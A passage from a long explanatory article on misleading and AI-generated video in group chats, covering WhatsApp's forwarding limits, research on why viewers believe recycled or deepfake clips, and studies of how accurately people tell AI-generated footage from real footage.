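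The new terms are stricter about recycled footage than about new AI-generated clips. A video of a football crowd copied from Facebook fails the originality test whatever its caption. A user who generates a video of a fake flood has arguably produced something original, so X would have to find it misleading or treat it as automated content, which the terms also exclude. The terms don't apply to the many people who post fakes without belonging to the programme.

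### What is different in a private group

People who share a clip in a family chat usually earn nothing from it. Jones says that worried people crave information, and someone who sees a video that seems to show a missile strike near a cousin's home may forward it before wondering where it came from. The others in the chat then find it easier to believe because it came from someone they know, not a stranger.

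WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end by default, so only the people in a chat can read them. The company cannot scan the chat for known fakes or send a fact-checker to look at a video. Group members also don't see the public comments under a post. Some people who reacted to the Albanian clip believed it and others doubted it, according to MEAWW, and a reader on Instagram could see the doubts. In a group of 30 neighbours, a correction appears only if one of them posts it.

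*Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (2020) found that images already debunked by fact-checkers kept circulating in public groups, which researchers can join with an invitation link. The paper proposed that WhatsApp label known fakes and restrict forwarding them, but acknowledged that this would help only to a degree and would depend on fact-checkers debunking the fakes first. Such a label could catch the Kraków crowd clip when someone reposts it, but not an AI-generated clip made an hour ago.

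#### Forwarding labels and limits

WhatsApp's measures are based on how often people forward a message, regardless of its content. In July 2018 the company introduced a label for forwarded messages and began testing a limit of 20 chats per forward, or five in India, Fortune (2018) reported. It extended the five-chat limit worldwide in January 2019, according to WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018). A message that people have forwarded five times gets a double arrow, as WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp* explains, and since April 2020 users have been able to forward such a message to only one chat at a time.

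WhatsApp added a further limit in 2022. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is enabling new forwarding limits*, a first-hand account of the test version, shows that any message that has already been forwarded can go to only one group at a time. The Star's *WhatsApp limits how many chat groups messages can be forwarded to* (2022) described the limit as covering messages that had been forwarded many times, which would have added almost nothing to the 2020 rule.

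WhatsApp reported a 25% fall in all forwards worldwide after the earlier limits. After the one-chat limit, it reported a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages (9to5Google, 2020). Both falls are large, but the company measured them itself, and encryption prevents outsiders from checking them. The figures also cover messages of every kind, including useful warnings and jokes, so they do not show whether people saw fewer false videos.

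*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding? (2019)* used data from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia to simulate how messages spread, and found that forwarding limits delayed highly viral content but did not stop it. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose two members of every group forward a clip. If each sends it to five new groups, it reaches more than 10,000 groups after four rounds. If each sends it to only one, the number of new groups doubles each round, and the clip still passes 10,000 groups in 13 rounds. With a limit of one group, it dies out only if, on average, fewer than one member per group forwards it.

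Real groups showed a similar pattern in 2019. Fabrício Benevenuto, a Brazilian computer scientist who studies them, told Poynter (2019) that the circulation of old and out-of-context images of nude university students had risen by 950% in 24 hours, with the five-chat limit already in force. That increase may have started from a small number, and it involved still images rather than video. He attributed it to public political groups being far more connected than the researchers had expected, so they could act as a backbone for spreading false content. The 2019 simulation study also suggests that members of such groups carry false content into private chats.

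The double arrow means a message has probably been forwarded many times, which can be just as true of a genuine flood warning. A missing arrow is even less informative, because the app counts forwards of the message, not of the video. If a neighbour saves the ship clip from X and attaches it to a new message, it arrives without a forwarding label, even if millions of people have already watched it.

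That neighbour knows where they found the clip, though, and can still send the link. The link leads to the account, the date, the comments and any corrections people have since added. If a message has a double arrow, the person who sent it to the group has probably never seen the original post.

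## Why viewers believe a misleading video

A viewer who receives a clip in a group chat has the picture, perhaps some sound, a caption and the sender's name. If the clip is misleading, they may accept that a camera recorded the scene, believe the caption, think worse of somebody, or forward it. These effects don't always occur together. Some social media users in India, for example, willingly share videos they know to be fake because the videos support their views. Experimenters therefore usually measure each outcome separately, and something that strongly affects belief may barely affect people's opinions.

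### Pictures that prove nothing

A picture can make a claim feel truer without providing any evidence for it. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012), in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, showed people the names of celebrities and asked them to decide quickly whether a claim about each one was true. For some participants the claim was always that the celebrity was alive, and for others that the celebrity was dead. Some names came with a photo of the person at work, which doesn't show whether the person is still alive.

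Participants who didn't know a name well answered "true" more often if there was a photo. The same photo helped convince some people that a person was alive and others that the person was dead. A few words of description worked about as well. Newman and colleagues called the effect "truthiness", the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for truth that comes from the gut. It also appeared with general knowledge, such as the claim that giraffes are the only mammals that cannot jump.

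According to Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), the best-supported explanation is that a photo makes a claim easier to process. They use the example of the claim that the liquid metal in a thermometer is magnesium. A photo of a thermometer doesn't show which metal is inside, but it brings the subject to mind at once. Fazio writes that people tend to treat that ease as a sign of truth. She adds that people are used to news photographs serving as proof, and that a picture makes an event easier to imagine.

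In *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts*, photos made claims more convincing when participants saw some claims with photos and some without, but not when each participant saw only one kind. A group chat resembles the first situation because it usually mixes plain messages and pictures. The effect also lasts longer than the few seconds it takes to answer, according to *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013).

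Fazio describes an experiment in which people read a news article about a hurricane, with a photo of a village taken either before or after the storm. Those who saw the damaged village were more likely to falsely remember that the article had mentioned deaths and serious injuries. If video works the same way, recycled footage from a worse earthquake could make people remember casualties that nobody reported, even if they never thought much about the caption.

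### Video against text

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) tested the common assumption that video is far more persuasive than writing. The study showed 7,609 Americans material from 72 short clips, of which 48 were political advertisements and 24 were popular YouTube videos about COVID-19. For each clip, it randomly assigned participants to watch the video, read a transcript that also described the pictures, or receive no information.

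The researchers then asked whether the event in the clip had really happened, for example whether Senator Bernie Sanders had said that public colleges should be free. Watching the video instead of reading the transcript raised this belief by 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread) in one experiment and 0.28 in the other. The average viewer was therefore more confident that the event had happened than about 60% of transcript readers.

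Video had much less effect on whether people agreed with the message, in this case that public colleges should be free, than on belief. Its advantage over text for agreement was 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations in the two experiments, and for willingness to share it was 0.08 in both. Across all 72 clips, the largest effect of video on attitudes was smaller than the smallest effect on belief.

Wittenberg and colleagues think video's real persuasive advantage may be smaller still, because a transcript is duller than an article. But their clips were genuine, so they measured how readily people accept real events. People might respond differently to false videos.

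A field experiment in and around Delhi and Patna used false videos, none of which needed AI. Interviewers showed each of 180 people one of three stories on a phone, as text, audio or video, and asked them to imagine that it had come from one of their WhatsApp groups. One story was about rice made of plastic. Another was about a "terrorist" whom villagers had caught posing as a clothes salesman with weapons taped to his body. He was actually a man who apparently planned to harm his former girlfriend. In the third, somebody had slowed down a recording of the politician Arvind Kejriwal so that he sounded drunk.

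On a seven-point scale, participants rated the videos' credibility at 4.58 on average, compared with 3.94 for audio and 3.87 for text. They were also more willing to share the videos with their families (4.37, compared with 3.58 for text).

Video's advantage over text was larger in India than in the United States, especially for sharing. In India it was about 0.4 standard deviations for credibility and 0.36 for sharing with family, the latter more than four times the American figure for sharing. Some of this may be chance, because only about 60 people saw each format, and the differences for sharing with friends and with others narrowly missed statistical significance.

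The two experiments also differ on who is affected. In the United States, video's advantage was about the same regardless of people's age, party, political knowledge or tendency to think things over. In India, video was more credible only to people who thought the story's topic didn't matter much, while those who cared about it found the text and audio versions more credible. If that result holds up, a video of a distant disaster could be more convincing to most of a group chat than to the one member with family there.

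Deepfake videos of politicians may be no more convincing than the same misinformation in other formats. Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, made new deepfakes with a professional actor and found them about as credible as the same misinformation in text or audio. Even so, more than 40% of a representative American sample believed in scandals that had never happened, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Hameleers (2024), in *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation*, also found that false audiovisual messages were no more credible than the same messages in writing.

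These results are compatible if a deepfake's flaws cancel out the advantage of seeing something happen. A deepfake can have an odd mouth or voice. Written lies and genuine footage with false captions don't have these flaws, so recycled footage would keep the full advantage of video. AI-generated clips would gain it as their flaws disappear, so experiments with older deepfakes may underestimate how convincing current ones are.

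### One clip under two captions

Newman and colleagues' photos suited "alive" and "dead" equally well, and a video can also suit very different captions. *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) tested this with a clip from a 2021 Vatican News interview in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, stressed the importance of Christian values in Europe. About 200 Austrians saw the clip in a Facebook post with an accurate caption about Christianity and peace. About 200 others saw it with a caption saying that she "openly admits" only Christian refugees from Ukraine are welcome.

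She doesn't say that in the clip. But once a viewer has read the second caption, her remarks about Christian values sound like the reasoning behind a discriminatory policy. Someone who checks the video against the caption will find the right person talking about the right religion. The interview also predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but the post didn't give its date.

The false caption lowered the post's credibility only slightly, from 3.78 to 3.36 out of 7, a difference just short of statistical significance. So judging how credible a post looked was not much help in telling the false version from the accurate one. The false caption didn't clearly persuade people either. Belief that von der Leyen favoured giving preference to Christian refugees was 3.87 with the false caption and 3.47 with the accurate one, a difference that could be due to chance. Opinions of her hardly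 differed.

Captions can also affect how people interpret what they see. One participant in the Indian experiment said the salesman story seemed real "since the boy looked like a terrorist". The weapons were visible in the video, but the idea that he was a terrorist came from the story. A viewer who had read that he was a jilted boyfriend would presumably have seen him that way instead.

### Repetition, familiar senders and prior views

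Since the 1970s, psychologists have repeatedly found that people rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before. A clip that arrives in three chats in one evening can therefore seem better supported, even though all three copies may come from a single post. Pictures can also make a claim feel familiar the first time someone sees it. According to Fazio, people are more likely to say they have already seen a newly invented headline if it comes with a photograph.

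People also judge a message by who sent it. In India, one of the main things people consider when deciding whether to forward a WhatsApp message is their tie to the sender. Relying on the sender makes sense when a neighbour writes that the road outside is flooded, but much less when the neighbour forwards a video of a flood in another country, which they probably know no more about than anyone else in the chat.

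Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, tested whether the reputation of the person in a video influences viewers. They gave 1,250 people in Britain a written account of a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most participants then watched a deepfake in which a woman said she had seen a local politician at the wheel. A voiceover introduced her either as a respected family doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with convictions for fraud.

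In an experiment with a deepfake video, participants were more convinced of a politician's guilt when they heard that the woman in the video was a doctor. Her reputation explained about 10% of the variation in their ratings, while a warning that the video was a deepfake explained 6%. The woman never witnessed anything, so her reputation should have made no difference to anyone who knew that the video was fake. The sender's reputation could have a similar influence in a chat, although the experiment didn't test that.

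In another experiment of the same size, the researchers gave the witness either a British or an Indian accent. British participants found the Indian-accented version more reliable and gave higher ratings of guilt after hearing it, although the researchers had expected them to find the British accent more credible. Spearing and colleagues suspect that participants noticed more flaws in the accent they knew. If so, group members may find it harder to spot what is wrong with a fake witness whose accent or language they rarely hear.

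The evidence is mixed on whether people are more likely to believe a fake that fits their existing views. Weikmann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people found deepfakes about abortion, drugs or immigration more credible if they already agreed with the message. In their own experiment, participants with stronger anti-immigration attitudes did not find the false posts any more credible, but they did think worse of von der Leyen after watching a deepfake in which she welcomed Christian refugees. The researchers had not planned this last analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than their main results. Barari and colleagues found that partisan bias affects how people judge genuine political videos more than how they judge fabricated ones. People's political views may therefore lead them to reject real clips as much as to accept fakes.

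People can also believe a clip because it fits what they already know, even if it doesn't support their politics. More than 70% of the Indian participants, whichever format they were given, explained their verdict by their own experience. One believed the plastic rice story because people had adulterated oil, turmeric and medicine before. Experience is a reasonable guide to whether something could happen, but the video may still show something else.

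### Breaking news and the decision to share

Participants in the truthiness experiments had to answer quickly, and people often judge breaking news just as quickly, while also frightened. Most research on emotion and misinformation uses written headlines. In these experiments, people told to rely on their feelings believe more false stories than people told to rely on reason. A frightening video may make people even more likely to believe a false story, but headline experiments can't establish how much more.

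Fear also gives people a reason to share something before they have decided whether it is true. In the Indian experiment, more than 60% of participants said they would share their story to raise awareness. One wanted to warn elderly relatives in poor health about the plastic rice. If the danger might be real, sending an unnecessary warning can seem better than staying silent.

In the same experiment, 78% of people who watched a video said they would share it, but only 58% thought it was real. At least a fifth were therefore willing to share a video they had not judged to be real. The gap was larger for text, which 67% were willing to share and 33% believed. Some may have wanted to share the story as a joke or as an example of a fake, but many probably treated whether to share it as a separate question from whether it was true.

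Researchers have tried asking people to think about accuracy before they share. In experiments, people who had just judged the accuracy of one headline tended to share fewer false headlines afterward, though the effect is usually small. Such a reminder can only help people who would have had doubts if they had stopped to think, so it will do little for someone who has looked carefully at a clip and still believes it. For deepfakes, Barari and colleagues found that broad political and digital literacy protected people from mistaken belief better than short informational prompts did.

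### Recycled footage compared with fabricated video

Weikmann and colleagues' experiment also compared the captioned clip with two kinds of manipulated video. All the false versions had the same caption. For the first kind, the researchers used ordinary editing to add audio from other interviews, in which von der Leyen really had said that Christian refugees were welcome. For the second, a deepfake, a voice imitator recorded a more explicit statement, and the researchers used a phone app to match von der Leyen's lips to it. All scores run from 1 to 7.

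| What participants saw | Credibility of the post | Belief in the false claim | Opinion of von der Leyen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clip, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Real clip, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Edited clip, false caption | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake, false caption | about 2.7 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

(The paper prints 2.37 for the deepfake's credibility, but its confidence intervals and overall average both imply about 2.7.)

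Participants found the deepfake the least credible version, but it still raised belief in the false claim by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the accurate post. The edited clip raised it by 0.44. Only the deepfake significantly damaged von der Leyen's reputation. How credible participants found the post didn't explain how far they accepted the claim. Weikmann and colleagues suggest that people remembered seeing and hearing her say the words, and that this outweighed their doubts. They also mention the sleeper effect, in which people remember a message after forgetting why they distrusted it, but could not test it because they surveyed people only once.

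The real clip with a false caption was the most credible of the three false posts, but it had the smallest effect on belief and reputation. Recycled footage might therefore be easier to accept but less persuasive, though the evidence is weak because the differences in belief between the three false posts were too small to rule out chance.

The clip is also unusual for recycled footage because von der Leyen never says what the caption attributes to her, so the false claim appears only in writing. In the corridor video from the Philippines, the ceiling does seem to be coming down, and only the place and date are wrong. A group member who watches it sees genuine footage that vividly shows what the caption describes. Recycled disaster footage may therefore be more persuasive than this experiment suggests.

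The deepfake may be just as unrepresentative. The researchers made it with a phone app and ran the experiment in spring 2023, and they acknowledge that a better one might have been more credible and more misleading. It also showed a famous person, so viewers could consider whether she would have said that, which they can't do with a clip of a collapsing building.

Other deepfake experiments have found modest effects. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested homemade deepfakes on 443 people. The videos gave some of them false memories of political scandals and in some cases cut the number willing to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but plain text was often as effective. Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* describes an earlier experiment in which people watched a fake Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Two versions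 left out the ending, which revealed that the video was fake. They were no more likely than the full video to convince people that Obama had said it, but they left many more people unsure.

### After viewers learn that a video is fake

People often let a video influence their judgment of the facts even when they know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, people watched a one-minute video in which a fictional official, John Carter, seemed to admit taking a bribe. Some had just read a warning that the video was a deepfake. A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words.

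In the second experiment, 87% of people who saw the deepfake without a warning judged Carter guilty because of it. A warning about that specific video reduced this to 47%, still far above the 10% in the control group. The third experiment used a newer type of deepfake, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. The warning cut belief in her guilt from 88% to 56%.

Some of these people may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky also looked at those who did. In the first experiment, 52 people saw the warning and agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 54% of them still relied on what Carter said in it to conclude that he was guilty.

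The fictional setting makes this hard to interpret. Some participants may have thought they were supposed to judge the confession as part of a story, just as people watching a crime film can consider the villain guilty while knowing the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. They also excluded people who couldn't recall where Carter said the money was hidden. This probably removed anyone who stopped paying attention because they knew the video was fake, which could make the warning look less effective than it was.

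Spearing and colleagues found the same pattern in much larger samples. In both of their hit-and-run experiments, participants who read a warning still believed more strongly in the politician's guilt than people who never saw the deepfake did. Combining the warning with the voiceover about fraud convictions only halved the video's effect. But the warning described the content as "likely to be false", so participants who answered "maybe" had not necessarily ignored it.

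They suggest that people dislike a gap in their account of events. If the witness was fake, nobody knows who drove the car, so people keep the politician in the story because they have no replacement. A correction to recycled footage can often supply the true story, for example that the "protest in Albania" was a football celebration in Spain. An AI-generated clip may have no true story behind it, so correcting it leaves a gap. If this explanation is right, people should find it easier to disregard a recycled clip than an AI-generated one, but these experiments tested only deepfakes.

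A fake can also damage someone's reputation even if viewers don't believe it. In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) reports on experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which deepfakes lowered support for politicians even among people who suspected the videos were fake. Fact-checks repaired only part of the damage.

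More thorough explanations may do better. The researchers behind the homemade deepfakes followed up with 300 people to test the explanation they had given at the end of the experiment, and found that the videos had no lasting effect on participants' beliefs or memories. Participants had little reason to doubt an explanation from the people who had made the videos, whereas a group member who writes "that's fake" under a neighbour's clip doesn't have that authority.

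## How well people can tell AI-generated video from real footage

To test how well people can spot AI-generated video, researchers nearly always mix AI-generated clips with real recordings, show them one at a time and ask whether each is real or AI-generated. In recent tests, people answered correctly between 57% and 78% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. All of these tests would count recycled footage as real, even if its caption were false.

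### What accuracy hides

Suppose two neighbours each judge 50 AI-generated clips and 50 real ones. The first trusts most clips and correctly identifies 15 of the AI-generated ones and 45 of the real ones. The second suspects most clips and correctly identifies 45 of the AI-generated ones and 15 of the real ones. Both are right about 60 of the 100 clips, but the first mistakes 35 fakes for real footage, while the second mistakes 35 real clips for fakes. The second neighbour might therefore tell a local group chat that genuine footage of a flood in the next street is fake.

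Researchers describe this difference with two rates. The hit rate is the share of AI-generated clips that a person correctly calls AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real clips that they wrongly call AI. The trusting neighbour has a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, while the suspicious one has rates of 90% and 70%.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates a person's ability to tell AI-generated clips from real ones from their readiness to say "AI". It assumes that every clip seems artificial to the viewer to some degree. AI-generated clips seem more artificial on average, but some real clips look odd and some AI-generated ones look natural. The viewer says "AI" whenever a clip seems artificial enough to pass their personal threshold.

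Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between a viewer's average impressions of AI-generated and real clips, in standard deviations. It is zero for someone who can't tell them apart. Response tendency, written c, measures where the viewer sets the threshold for calling a clip AI-generated. Zero is neutral, and a positive value means the viewer leans towards calling clips real.

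d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion to a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Both neighbours have a d′ of 0.76, so they are equally good at telling the clips apart. Their tendencies are +0.90 and −0.90, which are equally strong but in opposite directions.

### Everyday scenes

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Each person watched 18 silent clips of about seven seconds each, half of them AI-generated. The clips showed ordinary things such as someone making avocado toast, people dancing or a hurricane seen through a car windscreen. The researchers made the AI clips with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney and matched each one with a real clip on the same subject. No participant saw both versions of a subject.

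Participants were right 62.5% of the time. They identified 61.5% of the AI-generated clips and mistook about 36.5% of the real ones for AI. Their average d′ was 0.66, which means that a typical AI-generated clip looked more artificial to them than about three-quarters of the real ones. Their average response tendency was 0.02, which means they had almost no overall preference for answering "AI" or "real".

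These figures depend partly on which clips the researchers chose. They excluded generated videos that looked obviously artificial and dropped clips of unsuitable difficulty after a pilot test with 100 people. Participants were right about 66% of the time on entertainment clips but only 58% on environmental ones, which included wildfires and storms, the kind of scene people share after a disaster.

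### Different ways of making a clip

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, compared three ways of generating video by showing 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production the same 36 silent clips. Eighteen clips were real, six came from a text-to-video generator, six came from an image-to-video generator, and six came from "outpainting", in which a model extends a real video beyond the edges of its original frame. Participants could replay each clip as often as they liked.

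Participants identified 79% of the image-to-video clips as AI-generated, 49% of the outpainted ones and 43% of the text-to-video ones. They also mistook 36% of the real clips for AI, so they suspected text-to-video clips only slightly more often than real ones.

The study used a different generator for each technique: Google's Veo 3 for text-to-video, LTX Video for image-to-video and Wan VACE for outpainting. The gap between 43% and 79% may therefore just mean that Veo 3 was the better generator, not that text-to-video clips are more convincing than image-to-video ones in general. Each percentage also comes from only six clips, which five designers had picked as the best of several attempts.

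Across the three techniques in Sarfraz and colleagues' study, participants labelled about 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the real ones as AI. That is about 47% of all the clips, when half were actually AI, so if anything participants leaned slightly towards "real". The researchers concluded that people are biased towards assuming a video is AI-generated, but their figures don't support this. Participants raised many false alarms because they couldn't tell the clips apart well.

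Participants recognized only 48% of the real nature clips as real, which is no better than chance. Real footage of a dramatic sky or an unusually smooth sea can look artificial.

### Invented crises that begin with a real picture

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents RA-Bench, the test closest to fake news footage. The researchers built it from public videos of wars, disasters, accidents and other major events, cutting 675 source videos into scenes and keeping 1,830 real clips. For each clip, they took the first frame, had an AI model describe the clip, and gave the frame and a prompt based on the description to nine image-to-video generators. In one pair of real and generated clips, a rocket leaves the same launch pad in the same light.

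The companies behind the commercial generators filter out some dangerous requests, but Seedance 2.0's filters blocked only about one crisis clip in six. The human test included 1,522 clips from Seedance 2.0, compared with 1,828 from each of the four open-source models.

Twenty university students then judged the clips without knowing where they came from. Three students labeled each clip "real", "uncertain" or "generated". They identified AI-generated clips correctly 60.3% of the time and real clips 71.9% of the time. They called real clips generated 22.8% of the time and were uncertain the rest of the time.

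The average of 60.3% combines very different results for different generators. Reviewers recognised 75.8% of the clips from OmniWeaving, an open-source model, but only 45.1% of those from Kling and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0. All nine generators worked from the same frames and prompts, so the choice of generator can produce a gap as large as the one between the techniques Sarfraz and colleagues studied. ByteDance has since released Seedance 2.5, so people may recognise fewer than 40.7% of the newest fakes.

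Reviewers also varied widely. One labelled only 18.8% of the AI-generated clips as generated, while another labelled 87.5%. The share of real clips that a reviewer accepted as real ranged from 13.7% to 93.3%. These differences mostly reflect how readily each reviewer calls a clip AI-generated, so what people in a chat conclude about a clip may depend on who replies first.

#### Clips that fooled everyone

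Asking several people doesn't always help, because some fakes fool nearly everybody. In a study by Liang and colleagues, all three reviewers called 1,080 of the 16,038 AI-generated clips real. Two new reviewers then accepted 84% and 67% of those clips as real, compared with 34% for AI-generated clips in general. The 633 clips that fooled all five people were also difficult for the detection software the researchers tried. About half were made with Kling and Seedance 2.0.

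A person posting fake footage can make several versions and choose the most convincing, and viewers are more likely to forward a clip that looks real. The fakes that reach a group chat may therefore be more like those 633 clips than like the average clip in the test.

Some features of RA-Bench probably made the task easier. Real clips lasted up to 15 seconds and averaged about ten, while generated ones lasted no more than eight, so reviewers could have used length as a clue. About 90% of the videos were AI-generated, far more than in any ordinary chat, and reviewers may have adjusted their answers as they went.

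### A generator company's own test

In Runway's *The Turing Reel* (January 2026), 1,043 people each judged whether 20 five-second clips were real or AI-generated. Half the clips were made with Runway's Gen-4.5 model. Runway sells access to that model, so it benefits from showing that people can't tell its videos from real ones, but its method was reasonable. The company gave the model the first frame of each real stock video, generated each clip once and didn't discard bad results.

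Participants were right 57.1% of the time, correctly identifying 56.1% of the generated clips and 58.0% of the real ones. They were most accurate on clips of people, at 58% to 65%, and scored below 50% on clips of animals and architecture.

Runway announced that over 90% of participants couldn't reliably tell the difference, because only 99 of 1,043 people got at least 15 of 20 clips right. The average score of 57.1% is more informative, because that threshold is a poor measure of ability in such a short test. Someone who is right 65% of the time in the long run would reach 15 only about one time in four. And if every participant had the same 57.1% chance of being right on each clip, about 83 of them would have reached 15 by luck. The 99 people who reached it may therefore be little better than everyone else.

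| Test | People | AI clips called AI | Real clips called AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | 61.5% | 36.5% | 0.66 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | 57% | 36% | 0.53 |
| Runway | 1,043 | 56.1% | 42.0% | 0.36 |
| Liang and colleagues | 20 | 60.3% | 22.8% | 1.01 |

(The d′ for Xue and colleagues is the average of individual scores. The others follow from the overall rates in the table, with "uncertain" counting as not AI.)

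The hit rates are within six percentage points of one another, but the false-alarm rates range from 23% to 42%. Runway's participants caught almost as large a share of the fakes as the RA-Bench reviewers, but they were much worse at telling real clips from fake ones because they also called far more real footage fake.

#### Older tests

Earlier results aren't a reliable baseline for whether people are getting worse at detection, because differences in test design can affect accuracy more than years of progress in the generators. *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,276 people on images, sound and video from older AI tools, in a layout imitating a social media feed. Accuracy was 51.2% overall and 50.7% for silent video, lower than in any of the newer tests in the table. Cooke and colleagues suspect that people do worse under conditions that resemble ordinary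 browsing.

### What a verdict of "AI" is worth in a chat

In most of these tests, half of the clips are AI-generated. When a member of a group chat calls a clip AI-generated, the chance that they are right depends on the share of AI-generated clips in that chat.

Suppose a group member sees 1,000 clips, of which 100 are AI-generated. This base rate of 10% is an assumption. Suppose also that they perform like the average participant in Xue and colleagues' test. A d′ of 0.66 with that almost neutral tendency gives about 62% hits and 36% false alarms. (Perfect neutrality would give 63% and 37%.)

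Viewers would correctly label 62 of the 100 AI-generated clips as AI, but they would also mislabel 324 of the 900 real clips as AI. Only 62 of their 386 "AI" verdicts, or about 16%, would be right. Since 10% of all the clips are AI-generated, a clip they call AI would be only about six percentage points more likely to be AI-generated than one picked at random.

The same calculation for other base rates, including the two chats imagined earlier in connection with the June 2025 war, gives very different results.

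| Share of clips that are AI-generated | "AI" verdicts that are right | "Real" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a typical test) | 63% | 63% |
| 10% (the example above) | 16% | 94% |
| 4% (the war-news group) | 7% | 98% |
| 0.4% (the quiet family chat) | 0.7% | 99.8% |

The high figures in the last column don't reflect skill, because someone who called every clip in the quiet family chat real without watching it would be right 99.6% of the time.

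If 10% of the clips in a chat are AI-generated, someone who catches 62% of them would have to mislabel fewer than 7% of the real clips for most of their "AI" verdicts to be right. Even with the RA-Bench reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates, only about 23% of "AI" verdicts in that chat would be right. In the RA-Bench test, about 96% were right because nine in ten clips were generated.

Unlike in this example, people examine only the clips in a chat that already seem suspicious, and AI-generated clips are probably more common among these. If a clip shows a famous tower collapsing and no news organisation has reported it, the chance that it is AI-generated may be 50% or more before anyone examines the video closely. Most of the evidence then comes from the missing news coverage, since close inspection would raise the chance only from 50% to 63%.

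### Confidence and sharing

Xue and colleagues also studied whether people know how well they can spot AI-generated video. Before the test, participants guessed how many of the 18 clips they would get right and where they would rank among 100 American adults. After each clip, they rated how sure they were of their answer.

On average, participants expected to score 61.9% and scored 62.5%. Their average certainty, 63.7%, was also close to their accuracy. But they placed themselves at the 63rd percentile on average, when the true average must be about the 50th. People seem to know that the task is hard but think it is harder for others.

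Individual participants often misjudged their own performance by more than these averages show. The lowest-scoring quarter expected to get 59% right and got about 45%, while the highest-scoring quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Some of this is luck, because 18 clips are too few to measure a person's ability well. If everyone had the same ability, scores would still vary with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual standard deviation was 14. Many people in the bottom group were therefore unlucky rather than unusually bad at the task, and their expectations were more reasonable than their scores make them look.

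#### Sharing with family and friends

After each clip, participants also said how likely they would be to share it in a chat with family or friends. More overconfident participants were more willing to share, though the link was modest, at about a third of a point on a seven-point scale for each standard deviation of overconfidence. They were more willing to share clips they thought were real, but less willing to share clips they thought were AI-generated.

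This combination would spread a convincing fake, since a person who is wrongly sure a clip is real has no reason to hesitate before sharing it. But the experiment can't show that certainty causes sharing, and some people may choose higher numbers on any scale. The clips also showed harmless everyday scenes, so sharing one was not necessarily an attempt to inform anyone.

Participants who rated their AI literacy highly did better than others, but they also overestimated themselves more. This link between AI literacy and overconfidence held for expected score, expected rank and certainty. It is partly built into the questions, because one of the three AI literacy statements was "I can distinguish if I interact with an AI or a 'real human'", and people who agree with that will naturally expect to do well. Still, the people who seem most confident about AI may be only a little better at spotting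 it. Older participants did worse than younger ones but didn't expect to.

### Why advice about visible flaws ages

People are often told to spot AI-generated video by looking for strange hands, garbled writing and objects that break the laws of physics. Such errors are still useful when they are clear. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eye movements of 40 people watching real clips and clips from Google's Veo 3.1. In one AI-generated clip, a tennis ball slowly turns from green to brown while an orange ball rolls past. No ordinary camera would record that, so anyone who notices it has strong evidence that the clip isn't real footage.

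The flaw is hard to notice. People who thought the clip was real had looked more at other parts of the picture. In another clip, a burning stick pops a balloon while part of the apparatus changes from one stick into two. Viewers asked to describe the clip mostly watched the balloon, while those asked to detect AI spread their attention more widely and looked more at the apparatus. Even when looking for fakes, participants were right only 66.4% of the time.

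Watching a clip again probably helps. In a later experiment in *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed 40 people each clip twice before asking whether it was real, and accuracy was 78.4%. In one clip, juice pours from a glass dispenser while the level inside stays the same. Viewers followed the stream the first time and looked more at the level the second time. The later experiment used only filmed physics demonstrations and AI versions of them, on which participants in the earlier experiment had scored 70.8%. The gain from a second viewing was therefore probably nearer eight percentage points than the twelve suggested by the earlier experiment's overall accuracy, and some of it may come from differences between the two groups.

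If 10% of the clips were AI-generated and those viewers had the same error rate on real and AI-generated clips, about 29% of their "AI" verdicts would be right. That is better than 16% but still well below half.

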